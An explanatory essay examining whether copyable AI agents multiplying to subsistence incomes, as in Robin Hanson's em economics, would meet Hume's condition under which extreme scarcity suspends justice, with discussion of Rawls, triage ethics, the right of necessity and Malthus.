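# Malthusian populations of AI agents and Hume's claim that extreme scarcity suspends justice

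## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume argued that people keep rules of property because the rules are useful, and that the rules lose their force in a society so short of necessities that most of its members must die. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson argued that minds that run on computers would multiply, because copying them is cheap, until the typical copy earned about what it costs to run. Hanson was not writing about Hume's exception, but if both are right, a large population of AI agents might drift into the condition in which, on Hume's view, respect for property stops making sense.

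### Copies and emulations

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals over many steps by planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting. The argument concerns agents that somebody can copy and that need computing hardware and energy to run, which includes the AI agents in use today. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), a philosophical paper on whether AI systems could count as persons, describes the current design as a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text) inside software that supplies memory, planning and tools. Its examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

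Copying such an agent is undramatic. The trained model is a file of numbers. An operator loads the same file onto a second set of chips, passes along whatever notes and memory the first agent has built up, and now has two agents that start out identical and drift apart as they get different work. The second one needs no childhood and no schooling. It does need chips, though, and the chips draw power and give off heat that somebody must pay to remove. (Operators can serve many agents from one loaded model, so one more agent may take only a slice of a machine. The slice still costs money.)

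As a result, good workers stop being scarce in the labour market. A gifted human lawyer has only so many hours to work, but *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that clients can hire a single successful agent for many jobs at the same time. The paper warns that one agent with a large lead in reputation could take over a whole market.

Hanson's own case concerns a different sort of mind, the emulation, or em, which is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. (In 1994 he called it an upload.) To make one, engineers would take a brain apart, record the state and connections of each small unit, such as a cell or a synapse, and run a model of every unit on a computer. If these models are good enough, the whole should respond to input as the original brain would have. Nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks; Hanson compares the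 job to moving a program to a new machine without rewriting it. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. If someone did, they could copy an em by reading out its state and writing it to new hardware, and the copy would have all the skills and memories of the original.

Applying Hanson's economics to AI agents therefore extends it, and Hanson himself was cautious about doing so. He expected ems to come before human-level AI, and wrote in 1994 that many of his conclusions might no longer apply once AI arrived at competitive hardware costs. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he still guessed that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when the first ems appeared. Instead, working AI agents exist and human ems do not. AI agents, like ems, are cheap to copy and need hardware to run, but Hanson's assumptions about motives carry over less well. An em inherits a human's wants, usually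 including the desire to go on living, whereas an AI agent's goals depend on how its developers trained it. Companies and their customers also mostly decide how many agents run.

Two terms of account follow from the need for hardware. Running cost is what it costs per period to keep one agent operating: hardware, energy, cooling and space. Subsistence is an income equal to running cost, with nothing left over. Running cost leaves out the expense of training the agent in the first place, and the reason is arithmetic. Hanson told the technology site Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job must fall to

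running cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

Suppose training an agent for some job costs ten million dollars. To cover that cost, each agent must earn an extra million dollars over its working life if there are ten copies, but only an extra ten dollars if there are a million. The middle term therefore approaches zero as the population grows.

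### Malthus's principle of population

The English clergyman Thomas Robert Malthus gave the classic account of how a population ends up at subsistence in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). An unchecked population multiplies by some factor each generation. Malthus thought food supply grows at best by addition, as farmers clear another field or improve an old one. The population therefore eventually outgrows its food supply, however large the initial surplus. Suppose a village starts with one family and food for ten, the number of families doubles every generation, and the harvest feeds two more families each time. After four generations there are 16 families and food for 18, but after five there are 32 families and food for 20.

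In practice the village never gets there, because before that people marry later and have fewer children, or more people die. Better farming brings relief for a while, but then more children survive, and wages fall back to what barely feeds a family. A Malthusian state is one in which the population has grown until the typical income has fallen to subsistence. Hanson thinks that most humans before the industrial era, and almost all animals ever, lived at this level.

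Hanson regards the last few centuries, in which income per head has risen along with population, as a temporary exception to the Malthusian pattern. He argues that, over enough generations, selection should favour people whose values lead them to have as many descendants as the technology of the day can sustain. A few centuries is only about a dozen human generations, and the world has been changing too fast for selection to catch up. Copying would let it catch up, because making a new em would take no longer than making its hardware. The vocabulary has since spread beyond Hanson. *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom on what life might be like for biological humans in a "post-transition Malthusian state", where the transition is the arrival of machine intelligence.

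A Malthusian economy can be very rich in total. Hanson expects total wealth to rise while wealth per copy falls. Much of the income that doesn't go to the copies would be rent, which the owner of a scarce resource, such as land or energy, receives because the resource is scarce.

### The circumstances of justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls gave the name "circumstances of justice" to the normal conditions under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary. The idea comes from Hume, who asked his readers to imagine ordinary life with one feature pushed to an extreme. He thought rules of property would be unnecessary if everything were as plentiful as air, or if everyone cared for strangers as much as for themselves. They would also be useless under extreme scarcity or rapacity, but because they could no longer do any good. Actual societies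 fall between these extremes. People favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantage of fair dealing, and little is available without work, but work can produce a great deal.

The circumstances of justice include moderate scarcity and limited generosity. Rawls's list, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote at length, adds that many individuals live at the same time in the same territory, that each is open to attack, and that their powers are similar enough that none can dominate the rest. Hume had a version of this last condition too. He thought we would owe gentle treatment to rational creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, but that they could hold no property against us. Rough equality is the condition people most naturally worry about when they think of humans living beside machines. It is less of a problem among the machines themselves, since two copies of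 one model on similar hardware are about as equal as two agents could be.

The condition most under pressure is moderate scarcity. Scarcity must be neither too mild nor too severe, and Rawls and Hume set the upper limit in somewhat different places. Rawls excludes "conditions so harsh that fruitful ventures must inevitably break down", so his limit depends on whether cooperation can still succeed. Hume's limit depends on survival, and is reached when no amount of thrift or work can keep most people alive. A community might well be within one limit and close to the other.

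### The argument in seven steps

1. A copy of an AI agent costs little beyond the hardware it runs on.
2. Some agents, or some owners of agents, will make a copy whenever its expected income covers its running cost.
3. The resources that agents need eventually grow more slowly than the number of agents can.
4. So the number of agents rises until incomes fall to subsistence.
5. In extreme scarcity, justice is suspended.
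6. Subsistence is extreme scarcity.
7. So the rules of property lapse among AI agents.

A limited search found no published work that sets out the whole argument, though one may exist. The argument combines claims from separate sources, and it should not be attributed in full to any one author. Hanson holds steps 1 to 4, for ems, and Hume holds step 5. Step 6 has no obvious source, but the argument needs it because Hume wrote about people dying and Hanson wrote about wages.

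The closest passage in the literature is by Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who ask whether Rawls's conditions would hold for artificial persons, which could split into sub-agents using minimal resources and exist in numbers limited only by the available computing power. They single out moderate scarcity as one of the conditions in doubt. But their main worry differs from the conclusion of the seven steps above, that agents would be too poor for justice. They suspect that beings which live on computing power and electricity might be too self-sufficient for justice because they might not depend on others enough to need cooperation at all, and they recall Aristotle's remark that gods have no need to live in a city.

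Hanson does not draw this conclusion. In *The Age of Em*, ems work most of the time because their wages are near subsistence, but they live under law. He thinks law would in some ways become easier to run, because archived copies of an em could clarify what it knew and intended, and surveillance and tiny identity tags could protect property better than locks do now. His blog post *Prefer Law to Values* urges people to care less about whether future robots share their values than about whether everyone shares a law for settling disputes. That post is advice about what to want, so it is weak evidence that poor agents would obey the law. Still, someone who accepts steps 1 to 4 and rejects step 7 must reject step 5 or step 6, and Hanson's insistence that ems need not suffer hunger, pain or unexpected death suggests that he would reject the claim that subsistence is extreme scarcity.

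### What the steps take for granted

Step 2 requires only that "some" agents or owners make copies at low wages. Most could decline and it would make little difference, provided that the willing minority is too large to conspire to keep wages up and that nobody forcibly stops it. The bolder assumption is that law, agreement and the agents' own preferences place no limit on numbers. Agents cannot outnumber the hardware that runs them, so "can" in step 3 refers to how fast copying would go if hardware, energy and paying work were readily available. "Eventually" sets no date, so agents could spend a long time in a growing economy with incomes well above running cost before step 4 applied to them.

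Step 4 simplifies what Hanson wrote. He expected almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware and its supporting utilities. In 1994 he denied that uploads would become as poor as possible, since competition would not eliminate spending that raises long-term productivity. The simplification is harmless for most economic purposes, but it may matter a good deal to the claim that subsistence is extreme scarcity, because an agent that earns three times its running cost is in no immediate danger of stopping.

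The conclusion that rules of property "lapse" can mean that an agent does nothing wrong by taking another's computing time, or that agents will stop respecting one another's property. Either could be true without the other. Agents that owe each other nothing might still leave property alone because they fear a court or an armed neighbour, and agents that do have an obligation might steal anyway. An argument for the first reading needs moral premises, while an argument for the second needs facts about incentives and behaviour. The two readings are easy to confuse in Hume's account because he derives the obligation from the usefulness of keeping the rules.

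Justice can only be suspended where it already applied, so the argument also assumes that AI agents can stand in relations of justice to one another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow Rawls in tying full membership in a just society to two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for a conception of the good. They argue that an AI system could have both without being able to feel anything, but they doubt that any present system has either in the form personhood requires. On the view that property is a convention agents follow because it benefits them, the argument needs only agents that control resources, can tell whose are whose, and respond to the consequences of taking them. Even that goes beyond the usual arrangement today, in which a company owns the hardware. If one company owned every agent and every chip, it would have to schedule their use, but no question of property among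 the agents would arise.

Hume's exception also requires counting persons, since it concerns the fate of "the greater number". That is easy enough in a besieged city, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can duplicate itself at will and merge the duplicates again. If a thousand copies of one agent shut down for lack of funds and one keeps running with all that they knew, it is unclear whether a thousand agents have perished or none has.

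## What did Hume say extreme scarcity does to justice?

Hume discussed extreme scarcity in a single paragraph, as part of an argument about justice rather than as advice for a famine. He wanted to prove that usefulness to the public is the only source of justice and of the moral credit people get for it. He thought it was obvious that justice is useful, so he didn't argue for that. To show that justice has no other foundation, he imagined situations in which it was no longer useful and asked whether any duty to be just remained.

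### One change at a time

Hume begins with the case of plenty, where nobody would divide goods up because anyone who lost something could take another just as good. Some resources in the real world are already this plentiful. He cites Genesis for places where people owned water but not land, because there was more land than they could use and water was hard to find. So a society may need property rules for one resource but not another, depending on which is scarce.

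Hume next imagines that goods are still scarce but everyone is boundlessly generous. No one would then have a reason to mark the boundary between two fields. Families come close to this. Hume says that religious enthusiasts tried holding all goods in common but went back to separate property when their selfishness returned.

Hume then reverses both suppositions, replacing plenty with extreme want and generosity with a "society of ruffians". In the second case, a decent man has fallen among people so greedy and short-sighted that they are destroying their own society. He may pick up any sword or shield he finds, whoever owns it, because his own respect for property would protect neither him nor anyone else. There may be enough goods to go round, but he has no prospect of others keeping the rules too.

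Hume also gives examples from ordinary history of justice being suspended. A criminal loses some of the law's protection when the state punishes him, and countries at war stop treating each other's property as they would in peacetime. The laws of war then replace the laws of justice because they suit the new situation, though a civilised nation would drop those too against an enemy that kept none. So people can suspend one set of rules and still follow another.

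### What property is for

Hume thinks that in ordinary times property is useful because it encourages people to work by letting them keep what they make. Inheritance gives them a further reason to work. Sale by consent makes trade possible. Keeping contracts lets people trust each other enough to plan ahead.

Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* gives a fuller account of how such rules begin, in the section *Of the origin of justice and property*. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind, and someone who injures another's body can't take its advantages for himself. But external goods can change hands undamaged, and there are never enough of them. Each person comes to see that he does better by leaving other people's goods alone, provided they leave his alone. This becomes a convention without anyone making a promise, much as two men rowing a boat fall into a shared stroke.

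The benefit of justice comes from the whole practice, and single acts of justice can do harm. Hume says the public loses when an honest man returns a fortune to a miser. *Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice* gives the example of two men who both claim an estate, one a rich, foolish bachelor and the other a poor, sensible man with a large family. It would be kinder to give the land to the poor man, but nobody's possessions would be safe if everyone settled ownership by need or merit. One claimant's need is therefore not enough to set the rules of justice aside.

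Hume uses "justice" mainly to mean the rules listed in the same section of the *Treatise*: stable possession, transfer by consent and the keeping of promises. He doesn't mean fair wages, equal treatment or the whole of morality, so cruelty is still just as wrong during a famine that suspends justice in his sense.

Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, thinks that Hume's notion of justice is broader than commentators have allowed and includes obedience to law. But he agrees that the famine paragraph is only about property. On his reading, each convention solves its own problem. Property deals with insecure possession, while promising deals with our inability to see what other people intend to do. If so, a famine could make property pointless and leave promises useful. Two castaways who agree to take turns bailing out a boat still gain if both keep their word. Hume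 seems less willing to separate the two conventions. In the next section of the *Enquiry*, *Of Political Society*, he says that only the most extreme necessity can justify an individual in breaking a promise or taking another's property.

### The famine paragraph

Hume's condition is very demanding. Even with "the utmost frugality and industry", most people must die and everyone must be in extreme misery. This is a test of what the best possible effort could achieve. If most of a town is about to starve because merchants are holding back grain, the town fails the test, since it has the food. A society in which everyone is wretched but most people will live also seems to fall short, because Hume asks for mass death as well as misery. (Whether AI agents living at subsistence would pass is a separate question.)

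When the condition holds, Hume says, the strict laws of justice "are suspended" and give way to the stronger motives of necessity and self-preservation. That could mean several things:

- On the factual reading, people will stop obeying the rules. Hume's besieged city is an example of this, since he asks whether we can imagine starving men leaving food untouched out of respect for its owner.
- On the moral reading, people who break the rules do nothing wrong. This is the point of the shipwreck, where he asks whether it is any crime to grab whatever might save your life.
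- On the functional reading, the rules have stopped doing their job. Justice exists to keep order, and Hume says that when a society is about to perish, violence and injustice threaten it with nothing worse.

The factual claim gives Hume's theory little support, because the fact that desperate people steal is compatible with any account of justice, even one on which stealing in a famine is always wrong. To show that justice gets all its moral force from its usefulness, Hume needs the moral claim. He bases the moral claim on the functional one and states it outright in his summary, where he says that if you make justice useless, you "suspend its obligation upon mankind".

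Hume offers almost no separate argument for the moral verdict that extreme scarcity suspends justice. He believes readers will "readily" admit it, and then uses their agreement as evidence for his theory. Anyone who thinks shipwreck survivors still owe each other fair shares therefore rejects part of his evidence, as several later philosophers have done.

The functional claim is also stronger than its condition supports. Suppose a hundred people have food for forty. Most of them must die, so Hume's condition holds. But if they fight over the food and ruin half of it, only twenty will live. For the other twenty who could have lived, disorder is much worse than order. Hume moves from most members of a society perishing to the society itself perishing, and the claim that nothing worse can happen is plausible only in the second case. In the *Treatise* he had even written that life without society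 is "infinitely worse" than the worst situation anyone could face within it. He did not have to reconcile this with famine, because he imagines only more plenty and more generosity in that book.

### Granaries, bread and humanity

Hume's other two examples in the paragraph don't fit the word "suspended" very well. In "less urgent necessities", the government may open granaries without the owners' consent, "consistent with equity", so justice is still in force. He explains later in the section that property is subordinate to civil law, and that the safety of the people comes before any particular rule of ownership. Owners can thus lose control of their grain well before scarcity becomes extreme, but only by a public decision, which doesn't entitle their neighbours to break in. In a society with a working government, officials would probably open granaries long before anyone could appeal to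 the shipwreck example.

The other example is a group of people with no laws or courts who divide the bread equally in a famine, using force if they have to. Hume expects us to agree that they do nothing criminal. This is a little surprising, because elsewhere in the section he attacks equal division, saying that differences in skill and effort would upset it at once and that suppressing those differences would make everybody poor. But that objection assumes that effort makes people better off, and in his famine no amount of effort can save most people.

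Equal division is also a rule about who gets what, so it looks rather like justice. Taylor (2014), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, cites the philosopher C. D. Broad, who thought our approval of equal division in a famine counts against Hume. Cruise defends Hume with a similar case, in which one survivor of a disaster hoards all the supplies. He thinks we object because the others are badly off, and that concern for people's welfare is different from justice.

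Hume still leaves room for humanity, which is roughly a decent regard for other people's suffering. In extreme want, he says, a person may use any means that prudence suggests "or humanity permit". Humanity doesn't rest on a convention about property, so it can survive when the convention fails. As an example of what famine and shipwreck permit, Cruise describes taking the captain's prized lifejacket after he has told everyone not to touch it. It is much less clear that Hume would allow someone to pull it off the captain while he was wearing it. Hume never says where the limit lies. Among the ruffians there is hardly any limit, since they "no longer merit" the decent man's care.

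### Does the owner's right disappear?

If I may take the captain's lifejacket, either it is no longer his or I may take it even though it is his. Hume gives some support to both answers. In the shipwreck passage he speaks of "former limitations of property", as if they had ended. The *Treatise* makes a stronger claim, that there was no property before there were conventions. Hume refuses to say that violating property was allowed then, because there was none to violate. But in *Of Political Society* he speaks of necessity justifying "an invasion of the properties of others", which suggests that the goods still belong to them. Taylor reads the famine paragraph in this second way, with Hume keeping the notion of property and denying only that acts of survival are criminal.

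The difference would matter once everyone was back on land. I should presumably return the jacket if the captain's right survived, but if it disappeared, whoever holds the jacket when order returns might have as good a claim as he does. The word "suspended" fits the first possibility a bit better, since people usually expect a suspended rule to come back into force.

Hume also leaves it unclear whether the duty to respect property fades gradually or stops all at once. In the *Enquiry*, he says that moral obligation "holds proportion with the usefulness", so he thinks treaties bind nations less strictly than the rules of justice bind individuals. This suggests that the duty weakens as scarcity gets worse. In the *Treatise*, however, he insists that rights have no degrees. A man who hires a horse for a day has as full a right to use it that day as the owner has on any other. The two views are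 compatible if the reason for keeping a rule weakens steadily and the rule itself stops binding at some point. But Hume never says where that point is for a society that gets poorer slowly, as a growing population of AI agents presumably would.

### Unequal power and mutual advantage

Hume's most controversial case is the rational creatures, mentioned earlier, who are too weak to resist us. He denies them property because, again, it would be useless. The strong never suffer any inconvenience from using their power, so they gain nothing from restraint. Hume thinks this is our situation with animals. He is more critical when he turns to people. Europeans' superiority over American Indians, he says, "tempted us to imagine" that we stood in the same relation to them, and Europeans then abandoned justice and even humanity.

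Cruise argues that Hume's case of the weak creatures is about dependence. Shortly afterwards Hume imagines people who are completely self-sufficient, and says that they would be incapable of justice too. Cruise takes the two cases to be opposite extremes, with justice applying in the middle, where each side needs the other. He adds that strength can't be the test, since many animals are stronger than we are. This reading explains why Hume included the self-sufficient people, but it fits less easily with his description of the weak creatures as "incapable of all resistance", which sounds like a point about power.

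Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum are among the philosophers who criticize Hume here, and part of the dispute is whether he thinks of justice as mutual advantage, a deal that binds people because each of them gains by it. Such a theory seems to leave out anyone who has nothing to offer and can't fight back. Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, replies that Hume doesn't build mutual advantage into the circumstances of justice, which Hope describes as features of the world that no plausible theory of justice can idealize away. One can therefore accept that justice needs moderate scarcity without accepting that it protects only useful partners. Salter, in *Hume and mutual advantage*, similarly argues that Hume uses mutual advantage only to explain how property and promising began.

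The *Treatise* mostly supports them. Hume says there that people set up the rules out of self-interest, and he treats why they think it virtuous to keep the rules as a separate question, which he answers by sympathy with the public interest. But he also claims there that every individual benefits once all the effects of the rules are counted.

Who can claim the famine exception depends on why the rules of justice bind people. If the rules bind each person only because that person gains from them, they stop binding anyone who no longer gains, and a starving man in a rich city is already free to steal. If they bind because they are useful to the public, he is still bound, though the government may open the granaries for him. Hume's condition is about "the greater number", which fits the second view much better. On that view, the famine exception would not entitle an AI agent that could no longer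 pay its running cost to take its neighbours' computing time if most agents could still pay theirs.

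## Is Hume right that justice stops when there is not enough for all?

Suppose ten people are adrift in a lifeboat with six rations of food. Each needs one whole ration to survive until rescue, and anyone who gets less will last a few more days and then die. They can't catch fish or shorten the voyage, so at least four will die whatever they do.

Hume's exception doesn't strictly cover this boat, because it applies only when no effort could save the greater number, and six rations can save six of the ten passengers. It would cover the boat if there were only four rations. But it would be odd if the passengers had duties about food with six rations and lost those duties when a wave carried two away. Hume's own shipwreck example involves no counting, so he probably thought that the passengers in either case may grab what they can, within the limits of humanity.

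Other philosophers disagree with Hume. Some think that justice still applies but requires different things when there is too little to go round. An older tradition holds that a starving person has a right to take what others can spare. One could also argue that shortage is what makes people need property, or that justice never depended on scarcity at all.

### Rationing as a kind of justice

Adams and Mittiga (2021), in *Material scarcity and scalar justice*, argue that justice changes gradually as scarcity gets worse. They draw on the principles of triage, which hospitals use to decide who gets what when they can't treat everyone. In ordinary conditions, they think, justice includes egalitarian constraints, which forbid some kinds of unequal treatment even when such treatment would do more good. Past a certain level of scarcity, these constraints should gradually weaken and the consequences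 of a distribution should count for more. On this view, justice still applies in conditions that could reasonably be called extreme.

A hospital that is filling up shows how this might work. On a normal day, the staff wouldn't turn away an eighty-year-old with pneumonia because a younger patient would get more years of life out of the bed. With twice as many patients as beds, each patient's chance of survival may start to affect who gets one. With ten times as many, the staff might admit only people whom a short stay would save. But a nurse may never sell the last bed or give it to her cousin. If she did and another patient died as a result, that patient's family would complain of unfairness as well as cruelty, and could tell this treatment apart from losing out under an honest rule.

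People did make such complaints during the Covid-19 pandemic. *The COVID-19 Pandemic as a Severe Scarcity Condition* (Barbosa, 2022) lists news stories from Brazil, including one about an official form for reporting people who jumped the vaccine queue and one about rich patients who left a city with collapsing hospitals by air ambulance. Barbosa still agrees with Hume about the worst case, saying that justice is necessary but not possible under absolute scarcity.

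A defender of Hume can reply that triage in a pandemic is more like his example of the government opening the granaries than like his shipwreck, because most people live and the police still work even when beds and vaccines run short. Doctors also don't compete with their patients for the beds, whereas everyone in a lifeboat who proposes a way of sharing the rations has a stake in the result. So triage is good evidence that fair rules for severe shortage exist, but weaker evidence that people who are about to die have reason to follow them.

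Ethicists also disagree about what triage requires. Reid, a bioethicist at Dalhousie University, denies that there is a consensus in favour of maximising medical outcomes when resources are absolutely scarce, and argues that equality and discrimination still matter. Bioethics Today's *Pandemic Justice* distinguishes minimising deaths from maximising years of life, and argues that the pandemic was not extreme enough to justify maximising years. Whereas Adams and Mittiga describe a gradual weakening, *The role of social justice in triage revisited* describes a model in which a constraint holds up to a "break point" and may then give way. These disagreements make triage an unreliable guide to exactly what justice requires under scarcity, but they give Hume little support, because they are about which allocations are just.

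### What would people agree to in advance?

Rawls tested principles of justice by asking which ones people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own talents, wealth or place in society. He assumed moderate scarcity. Hubin's *Scarcity and the Demands of Justice* (1989) drops that assumption. As Barbosa quotes him, Hubin defines severe scarcity as a situation where no division of a society's wealth gives everyone a minimally acceptable share. This condition is far easier to meet than Hume's. A society meets it if even one person in a hundred must die however the wealth is divided, and the boat with six rations easily meets it too.

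Hubin considers several principles that people might choose. They would lead to very different results in the boat:

- Equal division gives each passenger six-tenths of a ration, and all ten die.
- Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Feeding six people does nothing for the other four, who would live slightly longer on equal shares. Applied mechanically, the difference principle therefore kills everyone too.
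- Utilitarianism aims at the greatest total welfare. It feeds the six passengers who would go on to have the longest and happiest lives, or who would do the most good for others.
- The "scarcity principle" arranges inequalities so that as few people as possible fall below the minimum. It feeds six passengers and doesn't mind which.

The scarcity principle is appealing behind the veil because someone who doesn't know which passenger she will be has a six in ten chance of living if the group feeds six people at random, and no chance if it divides the food equally. Hubin concludes that, under the same principle, the world's wealthy owe the poor a great deal as a matter of justice.

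It matters that the scarcity principle counts people rather than adding up shortfalls. The standard form of sufficientarianism, the view that justice is about everyone having enough, gives priority to bringing people up to enough "or as close to enough as is possible" (Knight 2021, *Enough Is Too Much*). One natural way to apply this is to minimize the total shortfall. With equal shares, ten passengers are each short by 0.4 of a ration. If six get a full ration, the other four are each short by a whole one. The total shortfall is four rations either way, so this rule ranks a boat with six survivors no higher than a boat with none. This example shows how sufficientarianism could be charged with giving the wrong distribution in lifeboat cases, a charge that Cato and Chung (2023) examine in *Why Not Prospect Utilitarianism Instead of Sufficientarianism?*

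Counting people is harder to defend when the minimum is higher than what a person needs to survive, because the scarcity principle may then make it right to let a very poor person become poorer in order to lift a slightly poor person just over the line. Knight thinks it is excessive to give "enough" absolute priority, partly because of how this treats the size of the benefits and the number of people who get them. The objection is weaker in the boat, where people need the minimum to survive.

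The scarcity principle still doesn't settle which six passengers eat. *Justice as Fairness in a Broken World* (Arvan, 2014) discusses Tim Mulgan's "broken world", where the climate has become so bad that resources can't meet everyone's basic needs. Mulgan thinks people behind the veil would choose a survival lottery that gives each person the best chance of survival that everyone can have. Arvan objects that they should choose only principles they would be willing to keep once they knew the results, and that hardly anyone would accept dying because they lost a draw. He would have people earn or forfeit shares according to how much they contribute to human survival, so that their choices, talents and work affect whether they live.

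Arvan is right that the losers might not accept the result, but neither would the losers under his own scheme. A passenger who is too ill to row has no more reason to accept death for being useless than death by lot. His scheme does better where effort can increase supplies, since rewarding people who find food may mean that fewer people die. In the boat, effort cannot produce a seventh ration, and a lottery seems fairer. *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* (Gibson, 2021) develops a Rawlsian approach to scarce health care that a lottery also fits, because the approach puts the fairness of the procedure ahead of any particular distribution.

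Like the hundred people with food for forty, the passengers can make things worse by fighting, so a rule for sharing the rations benefits the group even though it does nothing for the four who lose the lottery. Hume might accept that a lottery is the fairest way to choose and still doubt that it is useful, but his claim that justice becomes useless would be true only if no rule could affect how many people lived, or if nobody could count on the others to follow one.

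(His appeal to what readers will readily admit is also less secure than it looks. *Do Moral Views Change during a Crisis?* uses the term "crisis exceptionalism" for a tendency to abandon otherwise reasonable principles in a crisis. If people have that tendency, their agreement that anything goes in a shipwreck may reflect the pressure of the example more than a considered view.)

### The right of necessity

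Long before Hume, theologians and lawyers recognized a right of necessity, which allows a person in desperate need to take or use another's property. Thomas Aquinas defended it in his *Summa Theologica* in the thirteenth century. He argued that human law divides goods among owners, but that goods exist to meet human needs. He concluded that someone whose need is urgent and obvious, and who has no other remedy, may take what he needs, openly or in secret, without committing theft.

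The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave a different argument in *The Law of War and Peace* (1625). He thought that property began with an agreement, and that the people who made it would have wanted to depart as little as possible from natural fairness. He concluded that they must have kept an exception for extreme need, when the old right to use things in common revives. Under Grotius's limits on this right, the needy person must first try everything else, such as asking the owner or going to a magistrate, may not take from an owner in equal need, and must make restitution when he can.

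Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist, doubted that any common right had survived the division of property. In *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), he argued instead from the owner's duty of humanity. Normally nobody may force an owner to be generous, but a person in extreme need can enforce this duty. Pufendorf did not extend this to people whose own idleness had made them poor, and a similar limit might apply to an AI agent that became poor by copying itself.

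The right of necessity fits many ordinary judgments better than Hume's suspension does. Suppose a lost hiker breaks into an empty cabin during a blizzard and eats the food. Most people would say she did nothing wrong but should pay the owner back and should not take the silver. If the blizzard had suspended property rights, she would owe nothing, and a companion with plenty of food in his own pack could have taken food too. The right also protects one starving person in a rich city, whom Hume's exception does not cover.

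The right of necessity does not hold against people in equal need, so a needy person may take only from those who have something to spare. In a famine so general that nobody has anything to spare, it permits no taking, and whoever holds food may keep it. Yet Hume thinks the rules of property give way in these conditions. So when scarcity is worst, the right of necessity protects owners better than Hume's account does, even though it looks more generous to the poor.

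The usual objection is that owners can't feel secure if need entitles other people to take their property. Hume also objected to settling ownership by need. The limits answer this objection fairly well as long as emergencies are rare and temporary, because few people will meet the conditions and most of them can repay what they took. The limits work less well in a population that lives permanently near subsistence, because somebody would always be in desperate need, and an agent with no surplus this year or next can't make restitution.

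### Malthus on want and property

If Malthus was right, scarcity can also be the reason for having property. His target in chapter 10 of the 1798 *Essay* was William Godwin, a philosopher who blamed the established system of property for most human vice and thought that people who shared everything amid plenty would stop being selfish. Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, grants Godwin his ideal society and lets it grow. Britain starts with seven million people, who share food according to need and double in number every 25 years. Malthus assumes, very generously, that in each period the country can add as much food as it produced at the beginning. His figures, in millions of people, work out as follows:

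| Years | Population | Food for | Without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 77 |

Within fifty years, people pick corn before it is ripe and hide more than their share. Malthus calls these acts violations of justice, and they make the shortage worse by holding back the growth of food. Eventually the people hold a convention, where they agree to divide the land and to protect each man's stock with the heaviest penalties, including death. Some owners will have more than they need and will make others work for the surplus, but Malthus thinks depending on an owner is better than starving. He describes the restored system of property as "the best, though inadequate, remedy".

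At first sight this is the opposite of Hume's view, since want creates property here and destroys it there. But Malthus's convention responds to the shortage of the first fifty years, when there is food for three-quarters of the population and hard work can still produce more. Hume's condition doesn't hold, and he would have every reason to approve of property. By the end of the century there is food for less than a third of the people, and Malthus expects that "rapine and murder must reign at large". Hume would hardly be surprised. (Malthus admits that the extra millions could never actually exist, because misery would hold the population down first.)

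Chapter 10 suggests that property may become more useful as people get poorer, provided that they can still produce things and will produce less if others take what they make. This doesn't refute Hume about the most extreme scarcity, such as that of the passengers in the boat, who have nothing to grow. The argument applies much better to AI agents that earn barely enough to run, since they are still working.

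The second edition of the *Essay*, published in 1803, contains a harsher claim about people with no property. Collins quotes the passage in *Malthus and the feast* and notes that later editions omitted it. Malthus imagines a man born into a world that others already own. If his parents can't feed him and nobody wants his labour, he has "no claim of right to the smallest portion of food". The version that Rollins College reproduces adds that nature will turn him away from her feast unless he can move some of the guests to pity. Malthus thus allows him to hope for charity but denies him a right to anything, whereas Aquinas and Grotius held that he does have a right.

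The argument of chapter 10 doesn't establish this. It supports secure property because insecurity reduces the harvest, but a rule that let starving people take food the owner would never eat, and repay it later, might reduce the harvest very little. Malthus also needs the premise that feeding the destitute will produce more of them. He had argued something close to this in 1798, when he claimed that if parents could rely on general benevolence to feed their children, the population would outgrow any possible supply. Whether expecting help has this effect is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between people and agents that copy themselves.

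### Does justice depend on scarcity at all?

Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, argues that Hume and Rawls both misidentified what makes justice necessary. Developing a point from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, he imagines a land of plenty where one group wants to build a place of worship, another wants a different one instead, and a third wants none. More building materials wouldn't resolve their disagreement, so they would need rules of justice to settle it peacefully. Tebble concludes that scarcity can't explain why people need justice.

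Tebble doesn't think disagreement is the real explanation either, because even altruists who agreed about everything would face what followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek call the knowledge problem. Different people know different things about what is needed and how to make it. In a large society, nobody can collect all this knowledge in one place, because much of it quickly goes out of date or is hard to put into words, and everyone's decisions keep changing the circumstances that others have to respond to. Tebble thinks people need rules of justice, including rules of property and exchange, to coordinate despite this. Like Hume, he tests his claim by imagining extremes. If everyone knew everything, the rules would be unnecessary, and if each person could know only about his own needs, coordination would be impossible.

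But the land of plenty bears on only one of Hume's two limits. It may show that people would need justice even without scarcity, but not that they could have justice when scarcity is extreme. Step 5 of the argument about AI agents concerns only extreme scarcity. Tebble himself later describes justice as a procedure for dividing things up "under irrevocable conditions of moderate scarcity".

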